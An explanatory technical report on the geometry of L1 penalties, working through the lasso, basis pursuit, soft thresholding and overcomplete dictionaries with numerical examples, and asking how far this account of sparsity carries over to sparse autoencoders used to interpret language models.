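# Why L1 penalties produce sparse features, and how far the explanation holds for sparse autoencoders

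## Background: norms, sparse codes and sparse autoencoders

An L1 penalty is an extra term in a fitting problem that grows in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of the fitted coefficients. Its best-known effect is sparsity, meaning that many coefficients come out at exactly zero. Statisticians and signal-processing researchers have relied on this effect since the 1990s, often because a model with few nonzero coefficients is easier to interpret. In the 2020s, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, began using the penalty to train sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a larger network's internal activity as a short list of active components. The usual explanation for the zeros is geometric. The set of coefficient vectors with a bounded L1 norm has sharp corners on the coordinate axes, and solutions tend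 to land on the corners and edges.

### Three measures of size

The L0 norm of the vector z = (3, 0, −4) is the number of nonzero coordinates, which is 2. Its L1 norm is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, 3 + 0 + 4 = 7. Its L2 norm is its ordinary length, √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5. The L1 norm is also called the taxicab norm because it measures driving distance on a street grid. A place three blocks east and four blocks south is seven blocks away by taxi and five in a straight line.

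L0 is still called a norm, although strictly it is not one. Tibshirani and Wasserman point out in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression* that a norm has to scale with its vector, and the count of nonzeros does not. For example, (6, 0, −8) is twice as long as z but still has two nonzero entries.

Vectors with the same length, or L2 norm, can have different L1 norms depending on their direction. The vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5, but their L1 norms are 5 and 7. At a given length, the L1 norm is smallest for vectors on an axis, which have only one nonzero coordinate. In m dimensions, it is √m times as large for a vector whose coordinates all have the same magnitude.

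### The shape of the L1 ball

The L1 unit ball is the set of all vectors whose L1 norm is at most 1. In two dimensions it is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), whereas the L2 unit ball is a disc. In three dimensions the L1 ball is an octahedron, with six corners, twelve edges and eight triangular faces. The general name for this shape in any number of dimensions is a cross-polytope.

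In m dimensions, each axis meets the surface at two points, so the surface has 2m corners. Its largest flat pieces, called facets, each correspond to one choice of sign for every coordinate. Fixing the signs removes the absolute values and leaves a linear equation. In two dimensions, for example, if z₁ is positive and z₂ is negative, |z₁| + |z₂| = 1 becomes z₁ − z₂ = 1, which is a straight line. There are 2^m ways to choose the signs, so there are 2^m facets.

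The cross-polytope also has faces between its corners and its facets, and these matter most for sparsity. Any k corners, no two of them opposite each other, span a face made up of their weighted averages. Each corner has one nonzero coordinate, so a point on that face has at most k. For example, (0.3, 0, −0.7) lies on an edge of the octahedron and has two nonzero coordinates and one exact zero. A sparse vector is therefore one that, once rescaled to L1 norm 1, lies on a low-dimensional face of the cross-polytope. The number of faces with k corners is 2^k times the number of ways to choose k axes out of m. For m = 3, this gives the octahedron's 6 corners, 12 edges and 8 sides. With 4,096 coordinates, a modest size for a sparse autoencoder, the cross-polytope has 8,192 corners and 2^4096 facets, a number with 1,234 digits.

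### The lasso and basis pursuit

Least squares is the standard way to fit a weighted sum of vectors to a target. Given a target vector x with d entries and a matrix D whose m columns are the vectors to be summed, it finds the coefficients z that minimize the squared error ½‖x − Dz‖², where the ½ only simplifies the algebra. In statistics, x holds measured outcomes and the columns of D are predictors. Plain least squares generally gives every predictor a nonzero coefficient, whether or not the predictor is useful.

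Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed to keep the squared error and cap the L1 norm:

minimise ½‖x − Dz‖² subject to ‖z‖₁ ≤ t.

"Lasso" stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". Tibshirani wanted to combine the strengths of two older methods. Subset selection keeps a few predictors and drops the rest, which makes the model easy to read, but small changes in the data can change which ones it keeps. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared L2 norm, is stable but sets no coefficients to zero. In his main example, Tibshirani used the lasso to predict the level of prostate-specific antigen in men with prostate cancer from eight clinical measurements. It kept three: tumour volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Subset selection picked the same three, but with larger coefficients. This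 difference is the "shrinkage" in the name, a side effect that later caused problems in sparse autoencoders.

The lasso has a second form, with a price in place of a cap:

minimise ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Tibshirani and Wasserman describe an L1 penalty and a cap on the L1 norm as equivalent, because any solution under a cap t is also a solution under some penalty λ, and vice versa. Which t matches which λ depends on the data. A sparse autoencoder applies one λ to billions of different inputs, so the equivalent cap differs from input to input. For L0, which counts nonzeros, the equivalence holds in only one direction. Every solution of the L0-penalised problem also solves a problem with a cap on the count, but some solutions of the capped problem don't solve the penalised problem for any λ.

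The same formula also appeared in signal processing. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001, a reprint of a 1998 article) represents signals as combinations of elementary waveforms, called atoms, from a collection called a dictionary. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the signal has dimensions. A signal then has infinitely many exact decompositions, and basis pursuit selects the one with the smallest L1 norm. For noisy signals, it minimises a weighted sum of the L1 norm and squared error, as the penalised lasso does. An older technique, the method of frames, selects the decomposition with the smallest L2 norm instead. When Chen and colleagues applied it to a signal consisting of a single atom, it spread the signal over many atoms.

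It is hard to say who came up with the L1 principle first. Tibshirani submitted the lasso paper in January 1994, but Chen and Donoho published the principle in *Examples of basis pursuit* (1995) before the lasso paper appeared. Tibshirani noted that the lasso was related to Donoho's earlier work on wavelets.

### Why not count the nonzeros directly?

The direct way to get few nonzeros is to minimise the L0 norm itself. Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, studied the problem of finding, for a given matrix and target, the coefficient vector with the fewest nonzeros that fits the target within a given error tolerance. The hard part is choosing which coefficients to keep. With 4,096 atoms and ten nonzeros, there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ subsets to try, and each one needs its own least-squares fit.

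Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, describe finding the sparsest solution as NP-hard, which means that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, revised the proof for the penalised version and extended the analysis to non-negative coefficients, which most sparse autoencoders use. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and Bruckstein and colleagues also review conditions under which the L1 solution is the sparsest one.

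L1 is the p = 1 case of the penalties that add up |zᵢ|^p. Tibshirani and Wasserman note that it is the only case that gives both sparsity, which requires p ≤ 1, and convexity, which requires p ≥ 1. As p falls towards 0, each nonzero coordinate contributes an amount closer to 1, so the sum approaches a count of the nonzeros. In a convex loss, any point that no small step can improve is a best point overall, so a solver that only moves downhill cannot get stuck at a worse one.

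An L0 penalty is also impractical for training a network by gradient descent, which adjusts parameters according to the slope of the loss. The L0 norm counts nonzero entries, and the slope of a count is zero almost everywhere. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an L0 term would therefore give training no useful gradient.

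### From neurons to dictionaries

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, the activation vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. In the vectors considered here, each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A network with many such neurons is hard to explain neuron by neuron.

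One proposed cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input, each with its own direction in activation space) than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern form of the idea to earlier studies of embeddings. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm in that case because rare features are seldom active together, and the network's nonlinearity can filter out small amounts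 of noise.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Red, green and blue are stored as three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0). A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the point (1/3, 0). So does a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), because equal parts of all three colours cancel. The point alone therefore doesn't determine which colour was stored. If colours are assumed to be sparse, mixing at most two of the three primaries, dark red is the only candidate. This assumption excludes salmon and white, which need all three.

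In the same example, every set of amounts that lands on (1/3, 0) has the form (1/3 + c, c, c). The L1 norm is smallest at c = 0, which is the dark red. Its L1 norm is 1/3, while the salmon's is 7/3. The L2 norm is smallest at c = −1/9, which gives (2/9, −1/9, −1/9) and so uses all three colours, two of them in negative amounts.

It is less certain how far superposition accounts for real networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Barez and colleagues, four years later, still class it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because training can favour them even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues showed this with a toy model that has a single neuron and four equally likely features, no two of which occur together, each pointing to a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires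 for one feature only and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. Barez and colleagues add that the methods built to undo superposition can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Readable features are therefore weak evidence for superposition, and a failure of the hypothesis would not by itself discredit the features.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, an activation vector x is a sparse weighted sum of feature directions, x ≈ Dz, with an overcomplete dictionary D. Basis pursuit has the same setting, except that Chen and colleagues knew their waveforms in advance, while a language model's features have to be discovered. Dictionary learning finds the atoms (the columns of D) and the codes z together from many examples of x. Olshausen and Field did this for patches of natural images in 1996 and found atoms that resembled the responses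 of cells in the visual cortex.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does dictionary learning on a very large scale with relatively little computation. It is a network with one hidden layer, whose units are called latents. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero to produce the code z. A decoder then reconstructs x as a sum of the atoms weighted by z. Apart from biases and scaling, the training loss for each input is ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes a large L1 norm. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind, with 512 to 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. By 2026, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers used the L1 version mainly as a baseline for newer designs, many of which change how the network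 enforces sparsity.

Bricken and colleagues first tried classical dictionary learning, but gave up its exact optimisation in favour of the SAE for two reasons. The SAE can handle far more data, and they worried that the classical methods might be too strong and recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

That choice puts the familiar explanation in doubt. The corner argument is about the exact minimiser of the lasso loss for a fixed dictionary and a single input. An SAE's encoder produces a code in one pass, without searching for that minimiser, and training changes the encoder and the dictionary together. The encoder also replaces negative numbers with zero, which can produce exact zeros with no penalty in the loss, so the zeros alone do not show that the corners of the L1 ball caused them. The shape of the L1 ball also does not guarantee that a sparse code will make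 sense to a person. The question is which parts of the lasso's behaviour, including its shrinkage, carry over to a trained encoder and a learned dictionary.

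## How the corners of the L1 ball produce exact zeros

Tibshirani explained the zeros with a plot of two coefficients, one on each axis. Each ellipse around the least-squares solution joins pairs of coefficients with equal squared error. A diamond around the origin contains the pairs that the L1 cap allows. The lasso solution is the point where the smallest ellipse to reach the diamond touches it. If that point is a corner, one coefficient is zero. Ridge regression replaces the diamond with a disc, which has no corners, so zeros "will rarely result".

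Tibshirani claimed only that contact with the diamond will "sometimes occur at a corner". Chancelier, De Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, start from this passage and ask what mathematical conditions make a norm induce sparsity. The drawing doesn't show how often contact occurs at a corner. It also doesn't rule out zeros for ridge regression, because the disc's edge also crosses the axes, and an ellipse could touch it there.

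### The nearest point on a diamond and on a disc

Suppose the dictionary has two atoms of length 1, one along each coordinate axis. Then Dz = z, and the error ½‖x − z‖² is half the squared distance between the input and its code. The ellipses become circles around x, and the solution to the capped problem is the point of the ball nearest to x, called the projection of x onto the ball. The same is true of any dictionary whose atoms have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, with the inner products Dᵀx in place of x.

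Let the cap be 1 and let x = (2, 0.5). The nearest point of the diamond is the corner (1, 0), which falls short of x by 1 in the first coordinate and by 0.5 in the second. Moving along the upper edge to (1 − s, s) takes s off the smaller shortfall and adds s to the larger one, so the squared distance rises from 1.25 to 1.25 + s + 2s². Moving along the lower edge is worse because it increases both shortfalls.

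On the disc, raising the second coordinate from 0 to a small s lowers the first by only about s²/2, compared with s on the L1 ball. The nearest point of the disc to x is therefore off the axis whenever the second coordinate of x is nonzero. For x = (2, 0.5), it is about (0.97, 0.24).

The diamond does not always give a zero. With x = (1.2, 0.8), the corner (1, 0) falls short by 0.2 in the first coordinate and 0.8 in the second. Moving up the edge reduces the distance to x until the two shortfalls are equal, at (0.7, 0.3), where each is 0.5. Tibshirani's formula for two positive coefficients gives the same answer. Each coefficient is half the cap, plus or minus half the difference between the least-squares coefficients. The smaller coefficient reaches zero when that difference equals the cap. For greater differences, it stays at zero and the larger coefficient equals the cap. Tibshirani showed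 that the formula holds for two standardised predictors even if they are correlated.

Every x with |x₁| − |x₂| ≥ 1 lands on (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and every x with |x₂| − |x₁| ≥ 1 lands on (0, 1) or (0, −1). The inputs that land on each corner fill a right-angled wedge with its tip at that corner, opening away from the diamond. Between the wedges are four strips, each extending perpendicularly from an edge of the diamond. Inputs in the strips keep both coordinates nonzero. Each strip has a constant width of √2, the length of its edge, while the wedges widen with distance from the diamond.

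With a cap of t, the strips have width t√2, and an input lands on a corner when its coordinates differ in absolute value by at least t. A smaller ball therefore gives more zeros. For x = (1.2, 0.8), the second coordinate of the code becomes zero once t falls to 0.4.

In a simulation of 5,000 round loss functions with random sizes and positions, 66% of the solutions under an L1 cap had a zero coefficient, compared with 3% under an L2 cap. The 3% must be near misses that the numerical search counted as zeros, because an exact zero on the disc requires a loss function centred exactly on an axis. The 66% depends on how widely the centres are spread. If the centre x is equally likely to be anywhere in a square that runs from −a to a on both axes, the chance that the solution lands on a corner of the unit diamond is (1 − 1/a)², which is 25% for a = 2, 64% for a = 5 and 81% for a = 10.

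### Normal cones

The wedges are examples of a general construction called the normal cone. The normal cone of a convex set at a point p contains every direction y whose inner product with the points of the set is largest at p. Moving any distance from p in such a direction leaves p as the nearest point of the set. *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011) also uses the converse, that the normal cone at p consists of all the points that project to p, with p subtracted from each.

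At the corner (1, 0) of the diamond, the normal cone is the quarter of the plane where y₁ ≥ |y₂|. Shifting its tip to (1, 0) gives the wedge. At a point inside an edge, the normal cone is a single ray perpendicular to the edge. The normal cone at any point on the rim of a disc is also a single ray, pointing straight out from the centre.

A corner is thus the solution for a whole region of inputs, whereas each point of the rim is the solution only for inputs along one line. If x varies continuously, it has a positive probability of falling in a given region and zero probability of falling exactly on a given line. In this sense, L1 penalties produce exact zeros and L2 penalties do not. *The Geometry of Uniqueness, Sparsity and Clustering in Penalized Estimation* (Schneider and Tardivel, 2020) states that the lasso generally sets coefficients to zero with positive probability, while ridge regression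 almost surely sets none to zero.

The count works in any number of dimensions m. A face of the cross-polytope with k corners has k − 1 dimensions, and the normal cone at a point inside it has m − k + 1. These add up to m, so the inputs that land on any face, from a corner to a facet, fill a region with positive volume. On the surface of a round ball, the points with at least one zero coordinate form a set of m − 2 dimensions. The normal cone at each of these points is a ray, which adds one dimension, so the inputs that land on them form a set of m − 1 dimensions, which has no volume in m-dimensional space.

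The argument also holds when the loss contours aren't round. Bach, Mairal and colleagues (2011), in *Structured sparsity through convex optimization*, give the condition for any smooth convex loss: at a solution, the negative gradient of the loss must belong to the normal cone of the ball. For squared error, the negative gradient is Dᵀ(x − Dz), whose entries are the inner products of the atoms with the residual, the part of x that the code has not rebuilt. A code that uses only one atom, with a positive coefficient, is therefore optimal when that atom's inner product with the residual is at least as large as every other atom's in absolute value. Because this condition is an inequality, a small change in x usually leaves the zeros in place. For a disc, a zero requires an equality, which almost any change in x breaks.

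### More than two coefficients

*Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions* (Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2008) gives an exact procedure for longer vectors. If the L1 norm of x is already at most t, the projection is x itself. Otherwise, the procedure subtracts the same amount θ from every absolute value, replaces negative results with zero and restores the signs. θ is chosen so that the new absolute values sum to t.

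We find θ by sorting the absolute values from largest to smallest. If j of them remain nonzero, θ equals the sum of the j largest minus t, all divided by j. The correct j is the largest one for which the j-th value is above the θ computed from that j.

Let x = (0.2, −0.7, 0.8, −0.1, 1.0) and t = 1. If three coordinates stay nonzero, θ = (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 − 1)/3 = 0.5, which is below the third-largest magnitude, 0.7, as required. If four stayed nonzero, θ would be (2.7 − 1)/4 = 0.425, which is above the fourth-largest magnitude, 0.2. So θ is 0.5 and the projection is (0, −0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.5).

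As with two coordinates, if two active coefficients have different shortfalls, shifting some of the cap to the one with the larger shortfall improves the fit. At the solution, all active coefficients therefore have the same shortfall θ. A coordinate whose absolute value is below θ falls short by less than θ even when its coefficient is zero, so giving it any of the cap would worsen the fit, and its coefficient stays at exactly zero.

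The result in this example has two zeros and lies inside a triangle whose corners are on the second, third and fifth axes. In higher dimensions, most sparse solutions lie on edges, triangles and larger faces, not at the corners as people often say, although in two dimensions a zero does require a corner. Lowering t moves this solution to smaller faces. At t = 0.3 it is (0, 0, 0.05, 0, 0.25), on an edge, and it reaches a corner only when t falls to 0.2, the gap between the two largest absolute values in x. A solution can also have no zeros, either because it lies inside a facet, as (0.7, 0.3) does, or because the cap is loose enough that the least-squares solution already satisfies it.

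When the atoms are at right angles, a coefficient that reaches zero as the cap t falls stays at zero. Tibshirani noted that when the atoms overlap, the coefficients need not fall steadily as t falls.

### The same zeros from a penalty

Sparse autoencoders use a penalty, not a cap, and the diamond does not appear in their loss. The zeros can be derived without it. With atoms at right angles, the penalised loss splits into separate problems, one for each coefficient:

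minimise ½(x − z)² + λ|z|.

Suppose x is positive. Raising z from zero lowers the error at a rate of x to begin with, and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. If x is at most λ, the move doesn't pay. Lowering z below zero increases both terms, so z = 0 is the exact minimum. If x is larger than λ, it pays to raise z until the remaining shortfall x − z has come down to λ, which gives z = x − λ. Negative inputs work the same way with the signs reversed. The complete rule is soft thresholding:

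z = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ, 0).

This is the projection formula with λ in place of θ. For x = (1.2, 0.8), a penalty with λ = 0.5 gives (0.7, 0.3), the same result as capping the L1 norm at 1.

The kink in |z| at zero makes exact zeros possible. The slope of λ|z| is −λ to the left of zero and +λ to the right. The error has slope −x at z = 0, so the total slope jumps there from −x − λ to −x + λ. The minimum is at zero whenever this jump passes through 0, which happens for every x between −λ and λ. The ridge penalty λz² has slope 2λz, which is 0 at z = 0, so the total slope doesn't jump and any nonzero x moves the minimum away from zero.

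For a full dictionary, the standard tool is the subgradient. NYU's *Sparse Regression* course notes (2020) define a subgradient of a convex function at a point as the slope of a line (or plane, in higher dimensions) that touches the function's graph there and never rises above it. Where the function is smooth, the only subgradient is the ordinary slope. At z = 0, where |z| has a kink, every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. A convex function has its minimum exactly where 0 is a subgradient.

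Applied to the lasso, this gives conditions that Tibshirani and Wasserman state for any set of predictors. Write dᵢ for the i-th atom and r = x − Dz for the residual. Then z is a solution if and only if, for every i,

- dᵢ·r = λ sign(zᵢ) when zᵢ is not zero, and
- |dᵢ·r| ≤ λ when zᵢ is zero.

An atom's coefficient can be zero as long as its inner product with the residual is at most λ in magnitude. If λ is at least as large as every |dᵢ·x|, the all-zero code satisfies the optimality conditions. Every active atom still has an inner product of exactly λ or −λ with the residual, so the fit always falls short of the least-squares fit on those atoms, which causes the shrinkage.

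These conditions also link the solution to a face of the diamond. Chancelier and colleagues show that a nonzero solution of the penalised problem, divided by its norm, lies on the face of the unit ball that extends furthest in the direction of the negative gradient. The entries of Dᵀr that reach ±λ identify this face, and its corners lie on the axes of the atoms that may be active.

Kinks can produce zeros even when the loss has no squared error. For example, minimising the L1 norm over the colour amounts (1/3 + c, c, c) gave dark red because the slope of |1/3 + c| + 2|c| jumps from −1 to +3 at c = 0.

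### Large inputs under a cap and under a penalty

The familiar drawing of the L1 ball shows only a cap on the L1 norm. Each capped problem has a matching penalised one, but a fixed cap and a fixed penalty behave in opposite ways when the input changes size.

Tripling x = (1.2, 0.8) gives (3.6, 2.4). The coordinates now differ by 1.2, which is more than the cap of 1, so the code under the cap moves from (0.7, 0.3) to the corner (1, 0). Under a penalty with λ = 0.5, the code becomes (3.1, 1.9), which has no zeros. Halving the original x instead gives (0.6, 0.4), and now only the penalty produces a zero. The absolute values add up to exactly 1, so the point is already on an edge of the diamond and the cap leaves it unchanged, while the penalty gives (0.1, 0).

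The random inputs from the square show the same reversal. With λ = 0.5, a coordinate becomes zero when it lies within 0.5 of zero, so the chance of at least one zero is 1 − (1 − 0.5/a)². This chance falls from 44% at a = 2 to 19% at a = 5 and 10% at a = 10, whereas under a cap of 1 it rises from 25% to 81% over the same range. The wedges that make the diamond look so effective far from the origin occur in the capped problem. With a fixed λ and atoms at right angles, the inputs that produce zeros lie in bands of width 2λ around the axes, which don't widen with distance.

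A sparse autoencoder uses one λ for all its inputs, so the bands are the better picture. An L1 penalty removes coefficients that are small compared with λ, but it does not keep the number of active coefficients low when the input is large.

### Ridge regression, hard thresholding and other powers

*Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (Theodoridis, Kopsinis and Slavakis, 2012) compares three rules on the five-number vector used above. Its loss has no ½ in front of the squared error, so its λ = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5 here. The table shows the three results, sorted by size, using this report's scaling of λ.

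| Least-squares coefficient | L2 (ridge), λ = 0.5 | L1 (soft thresholding), λ = 0.5 | L0 (hard thresholding), λ = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| −0.7 | −0.35 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge regression with the penalty λz² divides every coefficient by 1 + 2λ, which is 2 here, so no nonzero coefficient becomes zero. Soft thresholding subtracts 0.5 from each absolute value, stopping at zero. Hard thresholding comes from an L0 penalty, which adds the same λ to the loss for every nonzero coefficient. Setting a coefficient to zero adds ½x² to the error, so keeping it lowers the total loss only when |x| is above √(2λ). With λ = 0.125, that threshold is 0.5.

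Hard thresholding leaves the values it keeps at full size, but its output jumps at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.49 gives 0, and an input of 0.51 gives 0.51. Soft thresholding turns the same inputs into 0 and 0.01. Theodoridis and colleagues call the hard rule unstable because of this sensitivity to small changes, and note that the soft rule introduces bias even for large inputs. The constrained versions differ in the same way. *Linear Inverse Problems with Norm and Sparsity Constraints* (2015) describes the projection onto vectors with at most k nonzeros, which keeps the k largest coefficients, and the projection onto the L1 ball, which shrinks all coefficients by a constant.

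The NYU notes compare ridge regression and the lasso on real data, predicting the temperature in Jamestown, North Dakota, from the readings of 133 other weather stations. With 135 training measurements, raising λ made the ridge coefficients shrink together, while the lasso coefficients fell to zero one after another.

Penalties of the form λ|z|^p show why p = 1 is the dividing line for exact zeros. When p is above 1, the slope of the penalty approaches zero as z does, so for any nonzero input, the error has the steeper slope near zero and the coefficient stays nonzero. For an input of 0.2 and λ = 0.5, p = 1.5 gives a coefficient of about 0.044, and p = 1.1 gives about 0.00004, which would look like zero on a plot but isn't. At p = 1, the penalty's slope stays at 0.5 however small z gets. This is more than the error's slope of 0.2 at zero, so the coefficient is exactly zero.

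When p is below 1, the slope becomes infinite at zero. This makes zeros even easier to get, but the penalty is no longer convex. With p = ½ and λ = 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a penalty of 1, and their midpoint (½, ½) has a penalty of about 1.41. A convex function's value at the midpoint can't exceed the average of its values at the two ends. The practical problem is that zero becomes a local minimum for every input, even a large one. For x = 3 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 4.5 at zero but only 0.86 at the best coefficient, about 2.85. A solver that starts at zero and only moves downhill never reaches that coefficient, because the first small step away from zero always increases the loss.

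The diamond gives sparse solutions because its corners are on the axes, not just because it has corners. The L∞ norm, for example, is the largest absolute value among the coordinates, and its unit ball in the plane is a square with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). This square is convex and has as many corners as the diamond, but its nearest point to (2, 1.5) is (1, 1), where the coefficients are equal and neither is zero.

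### The axes matter

Rotating the axes changes which vectors count as sparse. Suppose the two atoms point along the diagonals (1, 1) and (−1, 1), each scaled to length 1. Relative to these atoms, the input (2, 0.5) has coordinates of about (1.77, −1.06). Their absolute values differ by only 0.71, so under an L1 cap of 1 the code is about (0.85, −0.15) and has no zero. With atoms along the original axes, the code for the same input was at a corner. Rotation doesn't change the L2 ball, so under an L2 cap the reconstruction would be the same with either pair of atoms.

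This dependence on the axes is an advantage when the axes are meaningful. Ng showed in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that, for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the number of training examples needed to learn well grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. The result relies on each irrelevant feature having its own coordinate. A rotation would mix the irrelevant features with the relevant ones, and the correct coefficients would no longer be mostly zero. In dictionary learning, the atoms serve as the axes, so an L1 penalty gives sparse codes only if the dictionary contains suitable directions.

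### Reaching zero with an algorithm

Ordinary gradient descent usually doesn't reach zero exactly, even when the minimum is there. With x = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, for example, the minimum for a single coefficient is z = 0. If gradient descent starts at z = 0.1 with a step size of 0.1, each step subtracts a tenth of the slope, which is z + 0.3 when z is positive and z − 0.7 when z is negative. The coefficient goes from 0.1 to 0.06, then to 0.024 and then to −0.008. The slope is now negative, so the next step raises the coefficient to 0.062. It eventually cycles through roughly 0.069, 0.032 and −0.001. A smaller step size narrows this range but doesn't stop the cycling. Even a coefficient that starts at exactly zero, where software typically takes the slope of |z| to be 0, moves to 0.02 on the next step because of the error term.

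A proximal step first takes a gradient step on the squared error alone, then applies soft thresholding with a threshold equal to the step size times λ, here 0.05. From 0.1, the error step gives 0.11 and thresholding reduces it to 0.06. The next step gives 0.074 and then 0.024, so up to this point the path is identical to the plain one. The third error step gives 0.0416, which is below the threshold, so the coefficient becomes exactly zero. It stays there because the error step from zero reaches only 0.02. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) surveys proximal methods and several other solvers for penalties with kinks.

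When the L1 norm is capped, Duchi and colleagues take a gradient step on the loss and then project the result onto the L1 ball, which sets small coefficients to zero in the same way. In their text-classification experiments, each document was a vector with two million coordinates, one for each pair of words in the dictionary. On average, about a thousand coordinates were nonzero. Exact zeros save computation at that scale. The algorithm stores only the nonzero coefficients, and the time for each update depends mainly on the number of nonzero entries in the gradient and grows only logarithmically with the full dimension.

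## What happens when atoms overlap and outnumber the dimensions

When atoms are at right angles, a solver can compute each coefficient separately. A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles, so an overcomplete dictionary must contain atoms that overlap. Raising one coefficient then changes how much is left for the others to reconstruct, and infinitely many codes can give the same reconstruction. If the dictionary D is fixed and a solver finds the code with the smallest L1 norm exactly, the shape of the L1 ball still determines which codes are possible solutions. But D maps the ball from m dimensions down to d, and some of its edges and faces end up inside the image.

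### The flattened cross-polytope

The simplest case is basis pursuit, which picks the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that fit x exactly. The lasso approaches basis pursuit as λ shrinks towards zero.

D maps each corner of the cross-polytope to an atom or its negative, so it maps the whole cross-polytope to the smallest convex shape that contains every atom and its negative, a polytope P in d dimensions. It maps the codes with an L1 norm of at most t to a copy of P scaled by t. The lowest L1 norm of any code that rebuilds x is therefore the factor by which P must be scaled to just reach x. At that size, x lies on the surface of the scaled P, and the code uses the atoms at the corners of the face that x lies on.

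D maps the face of the cross-polytope that holds a sparse code either to the surface of P or into its interior. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting Faces of Randomly-Projected Polytopes When the Projection Radically Lowers Dimension*, say that a face "survives" if it stays on the surface. If it ends up in the interior, P reaches the input before growing to full size, so a code with a smaller L1 norm exists and basis pursuit returns that one instead. If the face survives, basis pursuit returns the original code, unless another code has exactly the same L1 norm. Whether the face survives depends only on which atoms the code uses and the signs of their coefficients, not on the coefficients' sizes.

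### Three atoms in the plane

Three atoms of length 1 at 0°, 45° and 90° have coordinates (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). With three atoms, the cross-polytope is an octahedron, which D flattens into a hexagon. All six of the octahedron's corners become corners of the hexagon, but only six of its twelve edges become edges of the hexagon.

One of the lost edges joins the two outer atoms. The input (1, 1) is the sum of these atoms, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. The middle atom can rebuild this input alone with a coefficient of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. For the input (3, 1), using the outer pair gives a penalty of 4, while using 2 of the first atom and 1.41 of the middle one gives 3.41. Replacing one unit of each outer atom with 1.41 of the middle atom always lowers the penalty by 0.59, so the code with the lowest penalty never uses both outer atoms with positive coefficients.

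The first and third atoms can still appear together with opposite signs. The input (1, −1) is the first atom minus the third, so its coefficients have an L1 norm of 2. Using the middle atom as well only increases the norm, so the octahedron's edge between the first atom and the negative of the third remains an edge after projection to two dimensions.

The same is true of the lasso at any λ. Schneider and Tardivel give a test for whether a pattern of signs can ever occur in a lasso solution. The pattern is treated as a code with entries 1, −1 and 0. If another code has the same reconstruction and a smaller L1 norm, no input and no λ will produce the pattern. The pattern (1, 0, 1) fails because (0, 1.41, 0) has the same reconstruction and a smaller L1 norm, whereas (1, 0, −1) passes.

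Whether the middle atom is the right answer depends on how the input was produced. For (1, 1), it gives the sparser code, so an L0 penalty would also favor it. For (3, 1), both codes have two nonzeros, so their L0 penalties are equal, but the L1 penalty is still lower with the middle atom. If the network had produced (3, 1) by adding the two outer features with strengths 3 and 1, the L1 code would understate the first feature, miss the second and report a third that wasn't there. A similar reduction in the penalty drives absorption in trained SAEs, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover.

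### At most d active atoms

In the three-atom dictionary, adding any multiple of (1, −1.41, 1) to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If all three coefficients are positive, subtracting more of this vector lowers the L1 norm at a steady rate until one of the outer coefficients reaches zero, where the norm is smallest.

If a code in d dimensions uses more than d atoms, some combination of those atoms with coefficients that aren't all zero sums to zero. Adding a multiple of these coefficients to the code's own leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and with the right sign it doesn't raise the L1 norm before some coefficient in the code reaches zero. Repeating this step leaves at most d active atoms, so there is always a code with the smallest L1 norm that has no more than d nonzero coefficients.

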